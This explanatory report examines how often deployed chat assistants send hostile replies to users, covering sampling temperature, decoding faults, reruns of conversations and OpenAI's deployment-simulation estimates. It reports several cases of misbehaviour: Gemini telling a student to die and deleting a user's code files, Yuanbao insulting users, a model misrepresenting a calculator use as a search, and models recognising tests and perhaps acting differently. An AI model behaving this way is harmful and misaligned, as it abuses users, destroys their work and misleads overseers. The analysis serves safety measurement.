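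Some of the flips came from the measurement. The judge sometimes gave different labels to identical replies, which accounts for at least 9 of the 81 requests that flipped for Qwen 2.5 at T = 0. Many flips were also between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the share of requests that flipped at least once across all 20 samples fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Larsen also relabelled the replies of two models with a second judge. Among replies on which both judges agreed, the flip rate for those models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%, so a good part of the instability seems real.

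Replies varied most where different kinds of reply were about equally likely. Of 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89.3% gave unstable results by Larsen's measure, while none of the 15 self-harm requests did. A threat in answer to a homework question is far less likely than an ordinary reply, unless something in the conversation has brought the odds close to even, so the flip rates are a poor guide to how temperature would affect it.

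The study is weak evidence about hostile replies. Every request in it was harmful, and the judge looked for compliance, not abuse of the user. Larsen ran small models without a system prompt and with truncation switched off. Each model gave only 4,380 replies at each temperature. By the rule of three, a batch that size could easily have contained no replies of a kind that occurs less than about once in 1,500, and the rates that matter for a mass-market assistant are probably far lower.

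### Why temperature zero is no cure

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the random draw and takes the highest-scoring token at every step, which is called greedy decoding. In theory, the same conversation then always gets the same reply.

In practice, a model often gives different replies to the same prompt even at temperature 0. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

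Rounding errors and the way servers group requests explain the variation. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. A user's reply therefore depends a little on how busy the server is. When He and colleagues rewrote the software so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 replies matched. Their software was slower, and even an improved version took 42 seconds on a test that took 26 with the standard software.

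Larsen saw the same effect in smaller models. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text across all five seeds for 73.4% of the requests, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%.

Differences this small can change the outcome only when two tokens are almost tied, so they will not make a one-in-a-million insult the top choice. They still make a hostile reply harder to investigate, because an engineer who reruns the conversation at temperature 0 may get a different answer.

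The more serious weakness of temperature 0 is that a hostile reply can be the most likely one. Greedy decoding always picks the model's most likely next token, which may continue the abuse in a conversation that already contains some, or begin it in one with an unusual feature that makes abuse likely. Apart from small numerical differences, every user with that conversation would then get a hostile reply, whereas with sampling some would not. The experiment by Angell and colleagues had a similar result for harmful help, since Llama 3.1 gave some harmful answers even with greedy decoding.

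Low temperatures also make repetition more likely. Once a phrase has appeared several times, a language model tends to give it a high probability of appearing again, and a low temperature pushes that probability closer to 1. If a model at T = 1 has a 5% chance of moving on after each repetition, the chance that it repeats the phrase at least 86 more times is about 1%. At T = 0.5, the chance of moving on falls to 0.28% each time, and the chance of at least 86 more repetitions rises to 79%. At T = 0, the model never leaves the loop unless moving on becomes the most likely continuation.

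The figure of 86 comes from a Gemini session that PC Gamer reported on in August 2025. After failing to fix a bug in a user's code, the assistant called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family and all possible universes, then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* dates reports of similar sessions from June to early August. In one from June, according to Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug*, Gemini wrote that it could no longer be trusted, then deleted the code files it had created.

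Logan Kilpatrick, a Google product manager, called the problem an "annoying infinite looping bug" on 7 August. According to Windows Central, Google DeepMind told Ars Technica that the bug affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic. That limit is not very informative for a service of Gemini's size. Kilpatrick's post did not mention temperature, so low temperature is only one possible cause. The loops were also not hostile replies, because the abuse was aimed at the assistant, not the user. But they do show how long a model can keep repeating an unpleasant phrase once it is in the text.

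Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0, because a lower value may lead to looping or worse performance, especially on complex mathematics and reasoning. Gemini 3 is a later generation than the models that got stuck in 2025, so the advice was not written for them.

### When the sampler itself goes wrong

All of this assumes that the software samples tokens according to the formula. Sometimes it doesn't, and users can then receive words to which the model assigned a very low probability.

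On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began producing text that made no sense. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traced the trouble to the step in which the system picks the numbers that stand for tokens. After a software change, some graphics processors returned incorrect results, so the system picked slightly wrong numbers. OpenAI fixed the fault within a day or so.

Anthropic found two faults of this kind in August and September 2025. In the first, a misconfigured group of servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. Some people who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. In the second, the software that ranks the tokens sometimes removed the most likely one. A version of this fault had already occurred in December 2024, when some of Anthropic's servers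 occasionally dropped the most likely token at temperature 0, the one setting at which it should always be chosen.

Neither company reported insults among the results. A fault that scrambles tokens at random should produce gibberish, and when a fault removes the most likely token, the model usually samples another polite word instead. To cause a coherent insult, a fault would have to produce an abusive opening that the model then continued. Anthropic noted that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, which makes this less likely. A faulty update would also tend to affect many people within a few days, but the two Yuanbao insults came more than six weeks apart, and nobody seems to have reported a wave of similar ones around either date.

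Phrases such as "abnormal output" could describe a sampler fault as easily as a rare draw from a system working normally. A company can check by computing the probability that its model assigned to each token in the reply. If the sampler was faulty, the reply would contain words that the model had given almost no chance of appearing at that point. In a rare but normal draw, every word would have had a realistic chance, though one or two at the start might have been unlikely. Neither Google nor Tencent has published such figures for its hostile replies.

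### Which settings are public?

Outsiders know little about the temperature settings that consumer apps use. OpenAI's 2024 report confirms that ChatGPT picks words at random, based partly on their probabilities, but doesn't give a temperature. Anthropic's report gives its usual top-p thresholds but no temperature for the Claude apps. Google publishes a default temperature of 1.0 for developers who build on Gemini 3, but the consumer app may use a different value. Google and Tencent did not mention temperature when they explained the hostile replies.

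Developers once chose the temperature themselves, but by 2026 Google and Anthropic were taking that control away. On its *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page, Google warns that the model ignores custom temperature, top-k and top-p values. According to a blog post by the software developer Vincent Schmalbach, the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignores them too, and Google has said that future generations will return an error instead. In *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash*, Google tells developers switching to that model to delete the three settings from their code.

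Anthropic has moved the same way with its newer models. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, lists the removal of temperature, top-p and top-k as a major change in Claude Opus 4.7, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* records the same removal for the next Sonnet model. OpenRouter ignores the old settings, but a developer who posted *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?* on the Devtalk forum reported that any value other than the default now caused an error. Both accounts can be true if OpenRouter discards the settings before passing a request on. At least one older model remains adjustable, since an entry of 3 November 2026 in Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) refers to Claude Sonnet 4.6 requests that set a non-default temperature.

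Companies now let users set the thinking level, or reasoning effort, instead of the temperature. According to Economist Writing Every Day's *Temperature vs thinking level for LLM products* (2026), this setting controls how long the model works on a hidden draft before it answers, not how random its choice of the next word is. The models still sample at random, but the company's own temperature setting now applies to everyone.

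People outside these companies therefore can't run the most direct experiment, which would be to take a conversation that led to a hostile reply, replay it at several temperatures and count the insults. Researchers can still run it on open models, whose sampling they control completely, but those are not the models behind Gemini or the Claude apps.

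## Is a hostile reply bad luck, or did the conversation bring it on?

The per-reply rate p is an average over all of an assistant's conversations, so we can't tell from p whether a particular insult was a rare reply to an ordinary conversation or whether the conversation was unusual in a way that made an insult likely. If the conversation made it likely, anyone who sent the same text would have run much the same risk.

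### Two assistants with the same rate

Call all the text that precedes a reply, including the system prompt and the assistant's own earlier answers, the conversation, c. Let w(c) be the share of all replies that start from c, and let e(c) be the elicitation probability, here the chance that a single reply drawn from c is hostile. Then

p = Σ_c w(c) × e(c)

Very different spreads of risk can produce the same average. Suppose two assistants each send two billion replies a day and have a p of one in 100 million. In the uniform assistant, every conversation carries that same risk. In the trigger assistant, one conversation in 100 million contains something that always produces abuse, and the others never produce any.

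Both assistants average 20 hostile replies a day. If the trigger conversations come from unconnected users, the daily counts also vary in the same way, so even a perfect record of complaints would look the same for both.

An engineer can tell the two assistants apart by restoring a conversation exactly as it stood before the hostile reply and having the model answer it a thousand times. The trigger assistant will give a hostile reply every time, while the uniform assistant will almost certainly give none, since the chance of even one is about one in 100,000.

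Real assistants probably lie somewhere between these extremes. All the assistants in the table have the same p.

| How the risk is spread | Hostile replies per day | Expected hostile replies in 1,000 reruns of a conversation that turned hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Every conversation has a risk of 1 in 100 million | 20 | 0.00001 |
| 1 conversation in 100,000 has a risk of 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 1 |
| 1 conversation in 1 million has a risk of 1 in 100 | 20 | 10 |
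| 1 conversation in 100 million always turns hostile | 20 | 1,000 |

In the second row, the conversation is 100,000 times riskier than average, but a hundred reruns would still all be clean about nine times out of ten. The engineer would need about 3,000 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing another hostile reply. A few clean reruns are therefore only weak evidence that the first reply was bad luck. Even one hostile rerun would be strong evidence that the conversation brought it on, because the uniform assistant gives a hostile reply only about once in 100 million tries.

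A company with many cases in its logs can go further. Conversation c accounts for a fraction w(c) × e(c) / p of all hostile replies, and a rerun of it turns out hostile with probability e(c). If an engineer picks a past hostile reply at random and reruns its conversation once, the chance of another hostile reply is

R = Σ_c w(c) × e(c)² / p

R is one in 100 million for the uniform assistant and 1 for the trigger assistant. If half of the hostile replies came from triggers that always work and half from bad luck, R would be about one half. R would also be one half if every hostile reply came from a conversation with an even chance of producing one. To tell these two cases apart, the engineer has to rerun each conversation several times.

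### What a rerun has to hold fixed

The test works only if the model receives exactly the same text, down to the spaces. It also needs the same model version, sampling settings and system prompt, along with any hidden documents or saved notes about the user that the software added. A change to any of these could remove a trigger, and the engineer would then mistake the hostile reply for bad luck.

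The assistant's earlier answers were random draws too. Suppose an assistant has a one-in-ten-million chance of answering a user's third message sarcastically, and a sarcastic answer leads to open abuse half the time. Rerunning only the last reply would produce abuse in half the tries, which would make the conversation look like the trigger. Rerunning from the user's first message would almost never produce abuse. The sarcastic answer was the rare event, and nothing the user typed was unusual. An engineer therefore needs both kinds of rerun, although the second is harder because the user's later messages may not fit the new answers.

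### Different repairs

The uniform assistant's 7,300 hostile replies a year would come from 7,300 unrelated conversations. Patching each one after a complaint would achieve almost nothing, because the next hostile reply would come in a different conversation. The company would have to lower the risk in every conversation, for instance with more training against abusive openings or a lower temperature.

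Fixing the trigger would end the trigger assistant's abuse completely. Engineers could find the trigger by removing one piece of the conversation at a time and rerunning the rest until the abuse stopped. If it were a stray space, the software could delete such spaces before the text reached the model. General training on ordinary chats might never fix the problem. A filter on finished replies would help with either assistant if it recognised the abuse.

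### Repeated draws and reworded requests

Angell and colleagues measured the effects of both random sampling and the prompt, but they sent harmful requests to small open models and counted harmful help. They did not study ordinary chats or count insults.

Their repeated-sampling test used no jailbreaks and kept each request fixed, so only the random draw changed between sampled answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests that got a harmful answer rose from 1.6% under greedy decoding to 74% after 10,000 samples. It rose from 1.6% to 63.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B and from 1.0% to 27.1% in Microsoft's Phi-4. For many requests, then, a harmful answer was possible but unlikely in any single sample. Requests also differed a great deal in how likely they were to get a harmful answer, since most of those put to Olmo 3 never got one.

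In a second experiment, Angell and colleagues had the language model Grok-3 write 25 rewordings of each request. Grok-3 refused to reword four requests about biosecurity, leaving 309 requests and 7,725 new versions. The rewordings generally kept the original meaning and were not attempts to trick the model being tested. The researchers then estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each version. The table gives their results for two requests, with the riskiest rewording of each in the last column.

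| Subject of the request | Model | Original wording | Riskiest rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making someone feel inferior because of their gender | Phi-4 | 5 in 1 trillion | 1.5 in 1,000 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 in 10 million | 1.4 in 1,000 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 14% |
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 9.3 in 10 million | 19% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3 in 10 million | 28% |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 2 in 10,000 | 45% |

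For Llama's answers about gender, the riskiest wording was 10,000 times as likely as the original to produce a harmful answer. Suppose a million people ask the question and one in a thousand uses the risky wording. On average, those thousand people would get 1.4 harmful answers in total, and the other 999,000 would get 0.14. A rare wording can therefore account for nearly all of a common question's average rate of harmful answers.

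The table shows the largest of 25 shifts, so a typical rewording would have a smaller effect. The smallest estimates are hard to check, because ten thousand ordinary samples can't confirm a probability of five in a trillion. The highest estimates are more secure, because when the researchers sampled directly from those rewordings, harmful answers appeared after fewer draws, as expected.

Angell and colleagues used single messages, while all three well-documented hostile replies came partway through longer exchanges. They note that their method could extend to conversations by simulating the user, and they suggest estimating rates on a realistic sample of safe prompts, which they had not done. It is therefore unknown how much a small change of wording affects the chance of abuse in a homework chat.

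### What rejection and hostility do to later replies

Other studies look at whole conversations, and some show how a series of ordinary messages can lead an assistant into an unusual state. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models a task, such as an unsolvable number puzzle or a real user's question, and rejected every answer. They collected 4,000 replies per model, and a judge model scored each for frustration from 0 to 10.

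Google's open model Gemma 27B sounded more upset after seven neutral rejections such as "No, that's not right. Try again," with its average score rising from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. More than 70% of these eight-turn conversations scored 5 or above, compared with under 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. With real users' questions, no model scored 5 or more before the third turn, so testing only single messages would have missed the problem.

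Soligo and colleagues also trained Gemma on 280 pairs of puzzle answers, one calm and one frustrated, to prefer the calm one. The share of replies scoring 5 or more fell from 35% to 0.3%, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of question and to longer conversations.

The effect can disappear within a turn. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), four bare rejections on ordinary requests raised judged frustration by 4.25 points, with increases in all twelve test scenarios. Frustration fell to near zero on the next turn, after a neutral message. If the chance of an insult rises and falls in the same way, a rerun that starts one message too late could miss the increase.

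Angry users also change replies. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, tested eight models in conversations that began with a harmless request and moved over five turns from frustration to sustained personal abuse. The assistant ended the task unconditionally in none of the 384 replies at each of the first three turns, in four at the fourth turn and in 62 at the fifth. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 24 of its 48 final replies, while four other models never did.

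The abuse got worse from turn to turn, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a conversation's length from that of its content. A smaller comparison suggests that content matters. On the same two tasks, 11 of 96 conversations with escalating abuse ended this way, compared with 1 of 64 in which the user was only frustrated. Guey and colleagues did not record whether any assistant insulted the user back. Gemini typically replied with a short notice that it would leave the conversation.

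An assistant's own failures may help to produce angry conversations. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) analysed 721,020 pairs of adjacent turns. After controlling for earlier hostility, conversation length and other factors, the odds that the user's next message was hostile were 1.25 times as high after an apology from the assistant as otherwise, and 1.72 times as high after a refusal. The apologies themselves may not anger people, because an assistant usually apologises after a mistake, and the mistake may be what annoys the user.

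The subject of the conversation matters too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how far Qwen 3 32B's internal activity moved away from its usual assistant character in conversations of up to 15 turns, with GPT-5 playing the user and 100 conversations for each subject. The activity moved a long way in conversations about emotional problems or AI self-awareness but only slightly in coding and writing. Length alone was not enough to cause a large shift.

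None of these measurements is a count of insults. The frustrated Gemma mostly criticised itself, like the Gemini session that repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times. A connection to hostile replies is still plausible, because *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) defines losing composure to include both despairing self-criticism and hostility towards the user, when the user is angry or keeps rejecting the model's work.

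### The Gemini conversation

Readers who opened the shared link quoted the Michigan student's last prompt on the technology forum Hacker News. It began with a statement about children in households headed by grandparents. It continued with the stray label "Question 15 options:", the words "TrueFalse" run together, the heading of a sixteenth question worth one point, the word "Listen", and a statement about adults' social networks as they age. Several commenters concluded that the student had pasted the text from an online test, and that "Listen" was the label of an audio button.

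Some commenters attributed the reply to chance and others to the conversation. One argued that with hundreds of millions of users, one-in-a-million replies are common. Another suggested that people who paste their homework into an anonymous web forum get this sort of answer, so a model trained on such forums had continued the text realistically. In *Why is Gemini telling the user to die*, a LessWrong thread, one person thought the long series of questions resembled a science-fiction plot in which an AI finally snaps. Another pointed out that some of the test questions were about abuse and proposed that Gemini was giving an example of it. Niusha Shafiabady, a computing researcher interviewed for Information Age's *Please die Google's AI abuses grad student*, said that Gemini had produced content based on the conversation's negative theme instead of answering the question.

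Reruns could test most of these ideas. An engineer could delete the stray labels, replace the questions about abuse with questions about gardening, or cut the first 15 prompts, and count the hostile replies each time. Without reruns, an explanation's fit with the reply is weak evidence for it. A language model samples each word based on the conversation, so even a hostile reply that came up by chance would probably reflect the conversation's themes.

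Outsiders who tried to reproduce the reply did not quite run this test. Most continued the shared chat with the death wish still in it. The claim about the stray space, relayed by PPC Land, is the closest to a rerun, but it includes no count, and it is unclear whether the poster had first removed the original hostile reply. If waiting or changing accounts made the abuse stop, as the same poster claimed, the text alone did not determine the risk. Google may have been changing its filters at the time, or different accounts may have been using different versions of the model.

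Notebookcheck reported that two of Gemini's three drafts were harmless, but nobody seems to have verified this. The case became known because of the hostile draft, so that draft can't be used to estimate how likely abuse was. The two harmless drafts rule out a trigger that works every time, but at the usual 95% confidence level they are compatible with any risk of abuse up to 78% per draft.

Google's statements include both "non-sensical", which suggests bad luck, and "specific to this conversation", which suggests a trigger. Google published no reruns to support either explanation, and its plan to block the shared chat would have ended the outside experiments. Anyone who saved the prompts can still send them to Gemini, but the app now uses later generations of the model, so a rerun without a hostile reply would be weak evidence about the November 2024 version. Nobody appears to have published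 a count of reruns from the original conversation.

Even an exact copy of the visible text might not be enough to reproduce the hostile reply. MSPoweruser's *Shocking Google Gemini response tells user to die* mentions speculation that hidden instructions had reached the model through an uploaded document or a Gem, a customised version of Gemini. There is no evidence that this happened. If it did, the instructions would have triggered the reply, and reruns without them would probably produce no hostile replies.

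### The Yuanbao conversations

The coding user's report of two insults within two hours is the best hint in the three cases that something in the conversation triggered the hostility. If every reply carried an independent risk of one in 100 million, and he received 50 more replies after the first insult, his chance of a second would have been one in two million. Even an assistant that sends two billion replies a day would produce such a pair only about once in 270 years.

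That is good evidence that the two insults were not independent bad luck, but it doesn't explain the first one. If both came in the same conversation, the first was still in the text Yuanbao was responding to and could have made the second much more likely. The Star does not report whether the user started a new chat in between. A repeat in a new chat would point to something in his code or his requests, or to a fault in that day's version of Yuanbao.

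A fault on that day would probably have affected other people. TechNode's *Tencent probes abusive language incident involving Yuanbao AI assistant* (2026) reports that multiple users shared screenshots and recordings of abuse during coding tasks. The Star describes a single user, and the phrases in the two accounts are nearly the same, so TechNode may have counted people who reposted his pictures as separate victims. If several users were affected, the case for a common cause would be much stronger.

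The New Year greeting resembles the rejection experiments more closely. Xiang had given about five instructions and had just complained about a picture when the obscenity appeared, and Tencent blamed abnormal outputs during multi-turn interactions. But the Gemma study did not test Hunyuan, Tencent's model, and repeated rejection had little effect on most of the models it tested. Those experiments also measured text, while this insult appeared inside an image.

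All three conversations had gone on for some time before the insult, but that suggests length played a part only if most replies come earlier in a conversation. If 30% of an assistant's replies came after a user's fifth message, three randomly chosen replies would all come after that point about 3% of the time. If 60% did, it would happen about 22% of the time. Tencent and Google could calculate the real share from their logs, along with the shares of replies that follow pasted text or complaints.

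Outsiders can't rerun either Yuanbao conversation because they have only screenshots and a recording, which don't include the system prompt or the exact spacing of the text. Tencent has not reported whether its engineers reran either conversation or, if they did, how often it turned abusive.

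## How often do deployed assistants produce abusive text?

The best public figures on abusive text come from a study OpenAI released in June 2026. A judge model (a language model that labels other models' outputs) checked about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, held between August 2025 and March 2026, for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Two of these, harassment and hate, cover abusive text. Neither is limited to abuse of the user, so the study doesn't directly measure the rate of hostile replies.

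### Replaying real conversations

Before releasing a model, companies usually test it on prompts that staff have written or have picked from real traffic because earlier models handled them badly. These tests reveal weaknesses but give little idea of how often those weaknesses will appear in ordinary use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in April, GPT-5.5 gave unacceptable answers to 17.8% of a set of difficult harassment prompts. OpenAI estimated the rate in ordinary traffic at 0.056% of replies, about 320 times lower.

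The second figure comes from a method called deployment simulation, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They start with recent conversations between users and the current model, remove identifying details, and pick user messages at random. For each message, they delete everything after it, and the new model writes the next reply in a setup that imitates the live service.

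An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. For the known kinds, the researchers forecast a rate by counting how many replies a judge model flags under fixed instructions. After the new model's release, they run the same judge with the same instructions on real conversations and compare the two rates. The judge in this study, GPT-5 Thinking, labelled only the last reply in each conversation.

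Replaying real conversations also makes tests harder for models to detect, and models may behave differently when they detect one. The researchers had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

### The measured rates

The last step of the method produces rates from real traffic. The table lists them per 100,000 replies, next to the forecasts that Williams and colleagues compared them with.

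| Model | Dates of the conversations | Harassment, forecast | Harassment, measured | Hate, forecast | Hate, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | None | 32.0 | None | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | 38.6 | 70.4 | 20.2 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | 29.2 | 56.0 | 27.6 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 25.1 | 39.0 |

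Harassment flags ranged from about one reply in 3,100 for GPT-5 to one in 1,400 for GPT-5.1. The GPT-5.4 sample contained about 700,000 conversations, so the judge flagged roughly 440 replies for harassment and 270 for hate. At two billion replies a day, GPT-5.4's rate would mean about 1.3 million harassment flags daily.

That daily figure is only an illustration, because the study leaves out much of ChatGPT's traffic. It covers only the Thinking models, which work through a problem before answering. It excludes users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, Temporary Chats, employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex and developers who use OpenAI's programming interface. It also excludes conversations with file attachments, so it would probably have missed a case like Yuanbao's New Year greeting, in which a man was editing his own photo. People who want help writing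 abuse may prefer Temporary Chats, in which case the measured rates are too low for ChatGPT as a whole.

### Abuse of the user and abuse on request

The study defines harassment as abusive, hostile or threatening content "directed at a person or group", unless it belongs under hate. Hate means abusive, demeaning or violent content about protected classes, such as people of a particular race or religion. Under these definitions, the death wish that Gemini sent to Vidhay Reddy would count as harassment, and so would a cruel message about a classmate that a user had asked ChatGPT to write. None of the 20 categories separates abuse aimed at the user from abuse written at the user's request.

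A judge may also flag abusive text that the model merely passed on. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% on a set of difficult hate prompts, down from 94.3% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate text that contained disallowed content. The judge had marked the translations as violations, although OpenAI's rules allow them.

A rough calculation suggests that few of the flagged replies were insults to users. The average ChatGPT user gets about 1,340 replies a year. If all of GPT-5.4's harassment flags were hostile replies and the risk were the same for everyone, 57% of users would receive at least one within a year. Insults from ChatGPT would then be a common experience, and public cases would not be news. Most of the flags were presumably for abuse that users requested or were mistakes by the judge.

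The study reports only overall rates, so outsiders can't tell how many of the flagged replies were aimed at the user. Someone with access to the 440 flagged GPT-5.4 replies could sort them by hand in a day or two. Even if none were aimed at the user, hostile replies might not be negligible. By the rule of three, zero in 700,000 replies is compatible with a rate of about four in a million, or some 8,600 hostile replies a day out of two billion.

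### How accurate are the forecasts?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the study, gives a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. An error of that size would turn a true rate of 10 in 100,000 into a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated setup and the live service. They estimate that without those differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

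The forecasts for harassment were all too low, by factors of 1.7 to 1.9. For GPT-5.4, the simulation also predicted a slight fall, but the measured rate rose from 56.0 to 63.4. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same rate as GPT-5.2 would have given a better forecast.

The same was true of many other categories. Before looking at the GPT-5.4 results, the researchers registered a prediction that simulation would beat the assumption of no change. It did so in 11 of the 20 categories, and the overall test did not support the prediction. Simulation was more useful for large changes. Among the types of disallowed content whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts.

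The history of these forecasts affects how far they can be trusted. Williams and colleagues registered a first set before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation and replaced that set on 20 April 2026, weeks after the release. They say that nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes by then. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two errors, including a mistyped rate that had made their method look better than it was.

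Rates also vary while a single model is in use. In the median category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it did between one model and the next. Updates to the system prompt and changes in what people use ChatGPT for may explain some of this. The 56.0 for GPT-5.2 is an average over about seven weeks, so the rate in any one week could have been quite different.

### The floor

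OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. That is close to the limit set by sample size, since three of the four samples contain about 200,000 conversations and a behaviour at that rate would appear about once in each.

The limit is higher for behaviour that nobody has thought to define. Williams and colleagues assume that they will notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if the sample contains at least ten examples. With 700,000 conversations, they can reliably find new kinds that occur at least once in about 35,000 replies. They found none for GPT-5.4. Unprovoked hostility at a rate of one in 100,000 would have produced only about seven examples, too few to be sure of noticing. They would also probably have classed such replies as harassment rather than as something new.

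Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the resulting bias, one of several statistical ways to estimate rates too low to measure directly.

### System cards since the study

OpenAI now publishes forecasts of this kind with some new models. The GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, predicted that 56 in 100,000 replies would potentially break OpenAI's harassment policy. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, predicted 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family. Taken at face value, these forecasts imply an 85% drop in harassment.

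Most of that fall probably reflects a change in measurement. OpenAI says it changed its simulation so much between the two cards that the older estimates are no longer comparable. For the July card, it also simulated GPT-5.5 again with the new setup and found statistically significant differences between the models only in sexual content and in replies about mental health, not in harassment. The estimate for GPT-5.5 seems to have dropped several-fold without any change to the model. A company tracking hostile replies over several years would have to keep its judge and its sampling the same, or measure the old models again whenever it changed either.

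Both forecasts describe what the model writes before other safeguards act on it, so OpenAI says in the GPT-5.5 card that it expects the real rates to be lower. The GPT-5.6 card also warns that the judge's labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour.

The simulation study did not include ChatGPT's faster Instant models. OpenAI has tested them on difficult prompts from real traffic. GPT-5.5 Instant avoided disallowed output on 82.7% of the hate prompts, a category that now includes harassment, compared with 90.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI did not mark the difference as statistically significant. As with GPT-5.5, failure rates on difficult prompts can be hundreds of times higher than in ordinary use, so these results can't be used to estimate how often Instant models produce abuse.

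### Counts from public conversations

Outsiders can replay public conversations but not private ones. WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed that researchers could publish their chats without identifying details. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about 100,000 of these conversations, had five recent OpenAI models write a new final reply to each, and compared the rates of misbehaviour in these replies with those in real traffic.

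The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data, but they still separated common problems from rare ones. 95% fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, and most were much closer. This is encouraging for outside researchers, who could replay the same conversations with any company's models. Sheahan and Carroll did so on a smaller scale, using 10,000 prompts with 15 models from four companies and asking GPT-5.4 Thinking whether anything in each reply was misaligned.

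WildChat has two serious weaknesses as evidence about hostile replies. By the rule of three, finding none in a sample of 100,000 would only rule out rates above about three in 100,000. About two-thirds of its conversations also contained no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. The three documented hostile replies came in longer exchanges, so if length does raise the risk, WildChat would understate how often they occur. Tests run through a developer service may also lack the system prompt and filters that a consumer app uses.

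An older collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, contains conversations from April to August 2023, mostly from Chatbot Arena, a site where people try out and compare models. OpenAI's moderation classifier labelled every message. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* analysed the labels on 1.5 million English messages from users. The classifier had flagged 3.65% of them for some kind of harmful content and 1.10% for harassment or hate.

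The analysis counted flags on what people typed, not on the assistants' replies, but these flags do show what a harassment category tends to contain. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 check 223 messages that the software had flagged for harassment but that their own list of hostile phrases had missed. Only 8.1% were aimed at the assistant. Many of the others asked for toxic text, such as racist jokes. When a model complies with such a request, its reply may well count as harassment or hate too, even though it doesn't insult the user.

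Flag rates also depend heavily on who uses a model. The share of conversations containing a harassing user message ranged from 0.54% for Claude 1 to 7.21% for fastchat-t5-3b, a small open model. Most of the variation was present in users' first messages, before any model had replied. A comparison of abuse rates between two companies' assistants would therefore partly measure how many of their users ask for abuse.

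### When the judge's mistakes outnumber the insults

Even a judge with an exact definition of hostile replies would flag mostly harmless ones, as an overly strict filter does. If one reply in a million is hostile, and the judge catches them all but wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, then 100 million replies would produce 100 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so about 99% of the flags would be false.

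Let s be the share of hostile replies that the judge flags and f the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. The rate of flags is then

flag rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

and the share of flags that are correct is

s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

When p is much smaller than f, f accounts for nearly all of the flag rate. The table shows the share of flags that are false for a judge that misses nothing (s = 1).

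| True rate of hostile replies | Judge wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 | Judge wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 | Judge wrongly flags 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% |

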